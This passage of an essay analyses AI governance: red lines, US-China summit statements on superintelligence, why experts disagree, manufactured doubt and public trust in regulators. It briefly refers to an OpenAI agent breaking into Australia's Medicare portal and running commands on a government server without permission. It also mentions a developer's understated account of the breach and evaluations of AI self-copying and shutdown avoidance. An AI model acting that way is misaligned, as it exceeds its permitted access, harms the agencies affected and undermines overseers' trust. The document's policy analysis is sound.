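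Weingast's main example is England. In the 1680s the Tories supported the Crown as it attacked the Whigs' political base. James II then turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined to remove him, and in 1689 they wrote a list of things no future king was allowed to do. The shared grievance came before the list, so this history is stronger evidence for Weingast's claim that a list helps to preserve limits than for the hope that writing one will create the will to enforce it.

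Red lines for AI are limits that developers or their systems must never cross, whatever the benefit. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. In Weingast's terms, the powerful actor is a frontier developer, or a government with its own frontier models, and the groups that must resist together include other governments, courts, customers and employees. Here too, a group can be tempted to stay quiet. For example, a government whose economy depends on a company's models has a reason to play down that company's intrusion into another country's computers.

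Governments already worry about similar AI risks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists four dangers that recur in policy documents from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It calls these risks undisputed, although it concedes that some people dispute the fourth. But the governments list these risks in separate documents, which they can all read, and none has promised to act when a limit set by another government is crossed.

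The same article favours treating models as frontier systems if their training used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. South Korean and Chinese frameworks already have reference points near the bottom of that range. Governments can agree on a count more easily than on the meaning of a word like "dangerous", but the count only identifies models for closer scrutiny. A red line has to describe something that went wrong, which is harder to word. The article's suggested definition of a critical incident includes behaviour outside intended limits and autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm.

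The Medicare breach is a useful test of both phrases. Whether it was a cyberattack that caused harm depends on what counts as harm. It was clearly behaviour outside intended limits, but that phrase also covers a chatbot answering a question it was supposed to refuse. A cruder rule, that no AI agent may run commands on a government's server without permission, would have left little to argue about. Crude rules cover some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. If Weingast is right, overseers should often accept these errors, because a limit that everyone recognises can lead them to act together, while a subtler one may not.

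Overseers also need to be able to tell whether a developer has broken the rules. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that rules become impossible to enforce when people continually dispute whether they have been followed. It adds that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It expects lasting rules on AI to emerge, if at all, in response to a crisis, roughly as the English rules did.

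### When everyone follows the same wrong signal

Uniting overseers around one public statement is dangerous if the statement is wrong. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) models people who want both to judge a situation correctly and to match everyone else's judgement. Each person has some private information and sees one public signal, and both contain errors. Because the public signal is evidence about both the situation and what others will do, people rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

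People give the public signal a weight of α / (α + (1 − r)β), where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of each person's private information, and r is how much they care about matching others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else matters). If the two sources are equally precise, people who care only about accuracy give the public signal a weight of one half, while people who care equally about accuracy and matching give it two thirds. Private errors differ from person to person, so they largely cancel out across a big group, but an error in the public signal pushes everyone in the same direction.

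This harm is real, but it outweighs the benefit only under narrow conditions. Lars Svensson pointed out in a 2006 comment on the paper that, in its model, making a public signal slightly more precise does harm only if people care more about matching each other than about accuracy and the signal is less than one eighth as precise as their private information. In the same model, a public signal at least as precise as the private information is always better than none. Few regulators have much private information about frontier models, so on this reasoning they should usually want more information published, even if it is imperfect.

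The model assumes that errors are random, but a developer's account of its own failure may be biased in its favour. OpenAI's first account of the Medicare breach understated what its agent had retrieved. If every agency and newspaper had relied on that account, they would all have misjudged the danger. Overseers may also stop gathering their own evidence once there is an authoritative statement. A scientific panel, such as the one the UN has set up, can improve the public signal, but any mistake it makes will spread further than a single regulator's.

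### What Washington and Beijing said they had agreed

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House published a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and an agreement to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China also announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, so both governments had publicly confirmed it. But a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that nobody had clarified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

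The two accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that Beijing valued Washington's use of the new term, which falls short of agreeing to adopt it. The name itself matters little, but a government that describes its own preference as a joint decision may do the same on a more important issue.

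On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account of the meeting, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It includes no reply from Trump and does not mention military AI. It still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

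The next day Bessent was much more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

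Even within his interview, Bessent described two different rules. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a commander ordered an attack and an AI system then picked the targets with no further human decision, that would satisfy the rule about launching operations but break the rule about any military decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not decided which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In Weingast's terms, the two countries have not agreed on what would count as a violation to resist.

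They have put such things in writing before. In November 2024 the White House stated that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a written declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. So there was time and a suitable occasion to publish the understanding on military AI too, but it wasn't published. Perhaps the leaders wanted room to interpret it, or perhaps they had agreed on less than Bessent said.

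Many people who were not in the room with Trump and Xi would have to carry out their agreement or notice a breach of it, including officers, diplomats, allies and whoever succeeds Trump in two years. A defender of informal diplomacy could reply, fairly, that whatever the two presidents settled is common knowledge between them, and could add that insisting on a text might have produced no agreement at all. But the two countries have a poor record with informal deals, several of which failed in 2025 because the sides disagreed about what they had agreed to, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

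In a crisis, American officers who believe Bessent may assume that a person approved whatever a Chinese system has just done. Chinese officers have only Xi's general remark about human control to rely on, and may not know that the Americans are assuming this.

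## How disagreement over facts affects decisions about AI

In the example of the three regulators, each was 90% likely to accept a warning after reading it. Real officials and experts are often harder to convince about AI, and two of them can disagree more after reading the same evidence. Some of these disagreements stop governments from acting, while others don't affect what a government should do.

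### Four kinds of disagreement

Tests settle many disagreements about what AI systems can do now. Services Australia, for example, could check for itself whether the flaw OpenAI's agent had found was real. Tests are worse at showing what a model could do with better tools or more attempts.

Disagreements about what AI systems will do are harder to settle, because the decisive evidence may arrive after the harm. Researchers call this the "evidence dilemma". *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* make very different predictions about the coming decades, yet the same test results can be consistent with both.

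People may also disagree about which evidence to trust. One official might trust a developer's own safety tests, another might trust only outside evaluators, and a third might give weight to theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

People sometimes present values as facts. The claim "This model is safe", for example, includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Two officials who both put the chance of a serious accident at 1% may still disagree about whether the model is safe, and further testing will not resolve their disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones.

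People often argue about the facts when they disagree about what to do. A minister who thinks a rule is too expensive, for example, may find it easier to question the evaluator's methods than to say openly that the risk is worth taking.

### Why the same report can divide people

Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator then reports that it is. Ana thinks the evaluator is right 90% of the time, whether a model is dangerous or safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives her new estimate:

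(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Ben thinks the evaluator is right only 40% of the time, so the same formula lowers his estimate from 50% to 40%. He and Ana agreed completely before the report and are now 50 percentage points apart. A second, independent report with the same conclusion would move Ana from 90% to about 99% and Ben from 40% to about 31%, so more evidence of this kind widens the gap.

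Ben's opinion of the evaluator is unusually low, because he thinks it is less accurate than a coin flip. He must think it warns about safe models more often than about dangerous ones, perhaps because he suspects that a rival company pays for the warnings. Someone who thought the evaluator was just guessing would stay at 50%. Ana and Ben need evidence about the evaluator's accuracy. If later events had confirmed 18 of its last 20 verdicts, Ben would have good reason to reconsider.

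People's views can also move apart without any disagreement about the source. In belief polarisation, two people with opposing views both become surer after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists had often called this irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that it can follow from ordinary probability theory. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, and two people agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on another factor about which they have different expectations.

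In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a real breakdown that a plant had safely contained. The supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents became surer that it was not. Jern and colleagues, who use the study as an example, suggest that supporters expect breakdowns and judge a plant by whether it contains them, while opponents see any breakdown as a sign of danger. People could react the same way when a developer catches a model that has broken out of a test, so overseers can't rely on near misses to bring people into agreement.

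Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 417 people saw how common four invented diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results. In one version, the result that went against their first judgement pointed to a rare disease, so they had good reason to dismiss it and become more confident in that judgement. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control version. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident, contrary to the theory. People's reasoning fits the theory only partly, even about diseases on which nobody has a political opinion.

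The theory also has trouble explaining changes of opinion that people can predict. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, a rational person's current opinion must match their estimate of their later rational opinion. Before Ana opens the report, she thinks it equally likely to raise her confidence to 90% or lower it to 10%, which averages to her current 50%. But people who join a campaign group can often predict how their opinions will change. Dorst thinks these predictable changes can also be rational, but has to drop some of the standard assumptions to defend that view.

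### When researchers stop trusting each other

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, built a computer model of a group of 2 to 20 researchers who all want the truth and share all their results honestly. The researchers are like doctors choosing between a familiar treatment, which works half the time, and a new one, which is in fact better. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. Those who favour it try it on some patients, and everyone sees the results.

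The researchers trust a result less when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. The probability that they give to a reported result E being genuine is

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

where d is the distance between the two people's beliefs, m is how quickly trust falls with distance, and P(E) is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing it. Once d × m reaches 1, the listener learns nothing from the report. If m is 2, that happens when two people are 50 points apart.

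In one example, a researcher who is 60% confident in a new treatment gets a good result and becomes 88% confident. A colleague who starts at 30% sees the same result but partly discounts it, and rises only to 45%. If the colleague had fully trusted the result, they would have reached about 68%, and the gap would have shrunk from 30 points to 20. Instead it grows to 43, so the colleague will discount the next result even more.

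Without distrust (m = 0), the simulated groups always reached a consensus, usually the right one. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended in permanent polarisation, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously because they depend on the chosen settings. A run also counted as polarised even if only one person continued to dissent. The more reliable finding is that greater distrust left more people believing in the worse treatment. Milder distrust (m = 1) did not divide the group permanently, but it made agreement take two or three times as long. That delay could be just as harmful to a regulator that must decide within months.

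O'Connor and Weatherall developed their model with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease in mind. Doctors on each side see similar patients and read the same papers, but regard the other side as quacks or as servants of the insurance industry. Nobody has fitted the model to AI researchers, so applying it to them is an analogy. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group, with beliefs less distant from either side, review the evidence.

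In a harsher version of the model, researchers take a distrusted colleague's evidence as a reason to believe the opposite, as Ben does. This seems to happen sometimes. *Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) found that American conservatives became more doubtful about climate change after learning that scientists agreed on it. But it is probably rare. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested factual corrections on 52 political issues and found none that reliably moved people's beliefs further from the facts.

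### What people disagree about, and how far they move

USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026) describes a poll, run with AP-NORC and released in September, in which 43% of Americans attributed the country's division to "relying on different facts" about major problems rather than to different beliefs. The poll measured opinions about the cause of division, and people may like this answer because it implies that their opponents would agree with them if they were better informed. In the same poll, 60% said they were very likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, but only 11%, down from 18% in 2024, had much trust in information from federal agencies, which produce much of the data.

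The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in the spring of 2023 in which people who disagreed about the risks of AI tried to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and eleven were worried about AI. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. After dozens of hours of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of the participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

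The sceptics and the worried group could summarise each other's case well. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed to the many species that died out after cleverer ones arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Much of their disagreement about the future therefore rested on a disagreement about which evidence counts.

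The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR (an independent evaluator) or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so sceptics who think such a finding unlikely will expect to change their views little, even if the finding itself would change them a lot.

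The Forecasting Research Institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and found the worried ones partly through the project's funder. Their stubbornness is therefore weak evidence of how an undecided legislator would respond to the same arguments. Academics who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects were more flexible, by their own account. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

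People's forecasting records so far give little guidance on whose view of existential risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared predictions from a 2022 tournament with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%, so both groups had badly underestimated AI. But across the 38 questions with known answers, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk.

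The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger panel of more than 300 experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explains little of the disagreement. In the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, only 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. A legislator who hears from one economist and one engineer may therefore not hear opposing views.

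Panel members have changed their forecasts of AI's impact, but more slowly than AI has advanced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 panel members gave nine months apart about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank 7 and electricity ranks 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. Three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, though one point is a large change on this scale. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

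The panel agreed more about large accidents than the earlier groups did about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. When forecasters considered a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, they disagreed partly about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

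### Manufactured doubt

Some disagreement is dishonest. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, supposedly to study the effects of smoking on health. O'Connor and Weatherall, drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), write that the committee selectively spread misleading results. The strategy was described in a 1969 tobacco company memo: "Doubt is our product." Regulators would hesitate as long as enough people thought the safety of cigarettes was an open question, so the companies didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe.

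Fossil fuel interests later did much the same. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting global warming accurately since the late 1970s, as Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2023.

Distrust is useful against such campaigns, although it also divides honest researchers. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added a permanently biased researcher to a model like O'Connor and Weatherall's, and found that the group did better when its members could learn to discount unreliable sources. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, rather than those whose beliefs differ from one's own. This is harder with frontier AI, where a developer may be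 the only source of results about its own model.

AI companies and investors spent heavily on American politics in 2025 and 2026. The biggest group was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group wants a single national approach to AI regulation, and Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Money* reports that its affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to override state AI laws. Public First Action, which favours more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

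Most of this spending does not look like manufactured doubt. Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration that might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). It spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation and was running for Congress. One advertisement attacked his past work at the software company Palantir, and current and former employees called the attack highly deceptive, according to Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026). If they are right, the advertisement misled voters about Bores without making false claims about AI.

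Bores lost his primary in June. But the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the candidates in close races whom Leading the Future backed in November lost too. By then the two largest AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and largely stopped, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that the real aim was to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether. That is plausible but hard to check, since a legislator who decides not to propose a bill leaves no record.

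Lobbyists have also made doubtful factual claims. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, which few researchers in the field would accept. But unlike cigarette makers, who denied that their product was dangerous, the heads of several AI companies say publicly that theirs could be. Many people therefore suspect that the companies have manufactured the alarm.

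### Acting without agreement

Overseers can often act without settling these disagreements. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model in use does four times as much harm as needlessly restricting a safe one. Restricting the model is then better if the chance that it is dangerous is above 20%. Ana, who puts that chance at 90%, and Ben, who puts it at 40%, should both restrict it, and Ben should still do so after the second report lowers his estimate to 31%. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 50% and they would disagree about whether to restrict it. Measures that do little harm if the model is safe have low thresholds, so people with very different beliefs can support them, but drastic measures need much more agreement.

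People can also agree on a decision for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. For instance, some people may want to protect an endangered species because it is useful to humans, and others because they believe humans have duties to nature. They can pass a law without deciding who is right. Sunstein thought judges and legislators often do well to settle a specific question without agreeing on the deeper theory.

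In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, including the ability to shut a model down, and let the state sue those whose models caused great harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. People who fear extinction and people who doubt the danger but want better evidence can both support those duties. New York adopted a similar law, sponsored by Bores, the same year.

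The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, avoids some disputes by using a training threshold, as the South Korean and Chinese frameworks do. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The US Congress found it easiest to legislate where people hardly disagreed. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, passed the House 409 to 2.

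These laws suggest that disagreement affects what a law demands more than whether one passes. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, and people who expect catastrophe soon may think it far too weak. The argument also continues after a law passes. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to have Congress override state AI rules but failed amid opposition from both parties. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws it considers excessive, according to Common Dreams. An agreement whose supporters have different reasons for backing it is also fragile when something unexpected happens, because they may not agree on what the rule was for.

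Some AI safety campaigners conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. They say governments already know of many cheap measures that would help but don't require them. For example, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured screening synthetic DNA orders to stop people from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus, but a year later no American law required it. The campaigners add that measures such as incident reporting would produce the evidence needed to settle the remaining disputes.

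Governments can act quickly on AI without waiting for experts to agree about its long-term dangers. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's first release on safety grounds by 2028. Two days later, the United States restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models had already been released, so the restrictions did not prove the forecast wrong.

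Still, political will is hard to separate from beliefs about the risk. A minister who thinks warnings about losing control of AI are hype won't push hard to prevent it, and the same campaigners complain that few senior officials take the danger seriously. Their critics reply that acting before people understand a problem can lock in bad rules. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful on almost any view of AI.

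Agreeing too early can also be harmful. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that a scientific community can drop a correct theory after a few misleading results, because once everyone abandons it nobody collects the evidence that would revive it. His main example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which most researchers gave up after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. In Zollman's models, groups whose members communicate less, or hold their views more stubbornly, can do better because they test each theory for longer. The disagreement does have to end eventually. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that communicating less helps mainly when the problem is hard. Judging the dangers of new AI systems is probably that hard, which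 is a reason to fund several evaluators with different methods.

Differences between countries could be useful in the same way. In *AI's greatest risk* (Philippine Daily Inquirer, 2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that states compete to define AI risk in ways that suit them. According to the scholar, the United States stresses existential danger from frontier models, which makes its companies essential partners in controlling that danger. Europe stresses ethics, where it has regulatory experience, and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. The scholar considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories" in which different national systems prove their worth.

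Letting governments set different rules works best for harms that stay within a country. If one government requires audits of hiring software and its neighbour doesn't, both can compare the results after a few years and adopt the policy that worked better. This approach works badly for systems that act across borders. For example, Australians had no say in the rules under which OpenAI trained the agent that broke into their Medicare portal.

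## How trust in institutions supports rules on AI

A government that has agreed on a rule for AI still needs developers to follow it, employees to report violations, and the public to tolerate its drawbacks. Fines and inspections can force some of this. But a regulator can check only a small part of what companies do, so it also depends on people who cooperate because they trust it or accept its right to decide.

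### What trust does for an overseer

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi asked why people pay taxes when no state can catch everyone who cheats. She called most tax payment "quasi-voluntary compliance", because people choose to pay but the state punishes some of those who don't. They keep paying as long as they believe the government will keep its side of the bargain and other people are paying too. Penalties support the belief that others are paying by reassuring honest taxpayers that cheats sometimes get caught.

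For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding, illegal parking and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought they ought to obey the police and courts reported breaking fewer laws. This sense of legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than their estimate of the chance of getting caught. It depended more on whether they thought the authorities had followed a fair procedure in dealing with them than on whether they had won or lost. However, Tyler relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and someone who likes to appear law-abiding may exaggerate both their respect for the courts and their good conduct.

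A frontier developer has lawyers, investors and competitors, so findings about Chicago drivers may not apply to it. John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai's *Trust and Compliance* (1994) is a closer comparison because it studied organisations. It found that Australian nursing homes complied better with standards after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But a nursing home inspector can see a dirty ward, while an AI regulator that trusts a developer in the same way may never find out that the developer has taken advantage of it.

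Levi's point about other taxpayers probably applies more strongly to AI companies than to people. A company that delays a model for safety tests can lose customers to a rival that skips them. Even a company that thinks the tests are worthwhile needs to believe that the regulator will make its rivals do them.

Trust also affects which problems a regulator hears about. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration began asking pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, but pilots had reason to hesitate because the same agency could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received well over a million. Pilots who report also get some protection from penalties, so NASA's neutrality doesn't fully explain the number of reports. Employees of AI companies in California who report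 problems now have legal protection under SB 53, but few will come forward if they doubt that it would save their careers.

Legislators need some trust in a regulator before they give it power. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that the US Congress gave agencies less freedom when the president came from the other party. Legislators who don't trust an agency's judgement can write the details into the law themselves. This works poorly for AI because a technical threshold may be out of date before Congress changes it.

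### What the pandemic can show

Public trust matters most when a decision requires the public to give something up. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, a group of health researchers, compared estimated infection rates in 177 countries through September 2021, adjusting for conditions such as national income and the seasons. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially those where people trusted one another, had lower infection rates. Among richer countries with a good supply of vaccines, those with more trust also vaccinated more people. Scores for pandemic preparedness, which mostly measure a health system's capacity and plans, had no meaningful association with infection rates.

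Assuming the relationship was causal, the researchers calculated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and about 40% fewer if every country had at least as much trust between people. The larger figure for trust between people fits Levi's theory, since people may accept restrictions more readily if they expect their neighbours to do the same.

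A comparison of countries can show that trust and low infection rates go together, and how much trust might matter if it were the cause, but not what would happen if one government became more trusted. Countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and better housing, either of which could reduce infections. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but nobody can adjust for all of them, and most of the variation between countries remained unexplained. They described the analysis as exploratory.

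Few AI rules require the public to give up as much as a lockdown did. If a developer has to run more tests, most people will never notice. Trust would matter more if a government withdrew a chatbot that millions of people used at work, or asked people to stop using an AI agent until a flaw was fixed. Many would have to give up something useful because of a danger they couldn't see, which is roughly what governments asked of healthy young people in 2020.

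### Why distrustful people want more rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer, found that people who distrust others tend to want more government regulation, even where they know that officials are corrupt. Countries where fewer people said that most others could be trusted had more regulation, such as more steps to complete before opening a business. Within countries, people who distrusted others were more likely to want the state to control prices and wages.

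In the economists' model, people first decide whether to become "civic". A civic person who runs a business avoids harming others even when doing so would be profitable, while an uncivic one pollutes or sells unsafe goods. The community then decides whether to require businesses to get permission before opening. The officials who grant permission come from the same community, so in an uncivic community many of them demand bribes.

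A simplified version with invented numbers shows why people might still want the officials. Suppose 100 firms want to open. Each honest firm benefits the community by 5 and each dishonest one harms it by 10. Under a licensing system, corrupt officials admit half the firms at random and take a bribe of 1 from each, which is also a loss to the community.

| Dishonest firms | Value without licensing | Value with corrupt licensing |
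|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 350 | 125 |
| 50 of 100 | −250 | −175 |

Licensing does more harm than good when most firms are honest. When half are dishonest, licensing leaves the community better off because fewer firms open, even though the officials take bribes and don't check anything. Voters can therefore reasonably vote to keep regulators they despise.

The full model has two stable outcomes. In one, people trust each other, regulate lightly and have good reason to stay civic. In the other, they distrust each other and regulate heavily, and officials take so much from honest businesses that people have little reason to become civic. Aghion and his colleagues found some support for this in the countries that abandoned socialism around 1990. Governments there removed many controls while people had little trust in each other. Trust then fell further, and people wanted more state control.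 This is better evidence than a comparison of many countries at a single point in time, but so much else changed in those years that we can't be sure what caused what.

The model predicts that people who distrust AI companies will want AI rules even if they expect politicians to write them badly. This seems to describe the United States in 2026 fairly well. The corrupt licensing in the example works only because it reduces the number of firms, which takes no skill or honesty. This suggests that people who doubt both companies and regulators will prefer simple limits, such as a pause or a ban on new data centres, to a system in which experts judge each model. In a survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proved it safe. Opposition to data centres also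 fits the prediction, although higher electricity bills alone could explain it.

But in the model, dishonest firms will get most of the licences if they are the most willing to pay bribes. In the example with 50 dishonest firms, giving all 50 licences to them would lower the value to −550, far worse than having no licensing. Even without bribes, an AI regulator that depended on the industry for its staff and information could fail in much the same way, by approving the companies that lobbied it hardest.

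Distrust can help get a law passed and then make it harder to carry out. Voters who are angry with AI companies may push legislators to create a regulator, but the regulator will later need the companies to report honestly and the voters to be patient.

### Whom people trust to govern AI

In the most recent American polls, the public wants AI rules but has little faith in either party to provide them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. On AI, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle AI better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Yet about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or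 very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Two weeks later, a poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 49% trusted neither party on AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Two thirds of respondents, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate the technology. The rise from 39% to 49% probably doesn't show a collapse in trust, because nearly 2 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll said they trusted both parties equally, an answer the ABC poll seems not to have offered.

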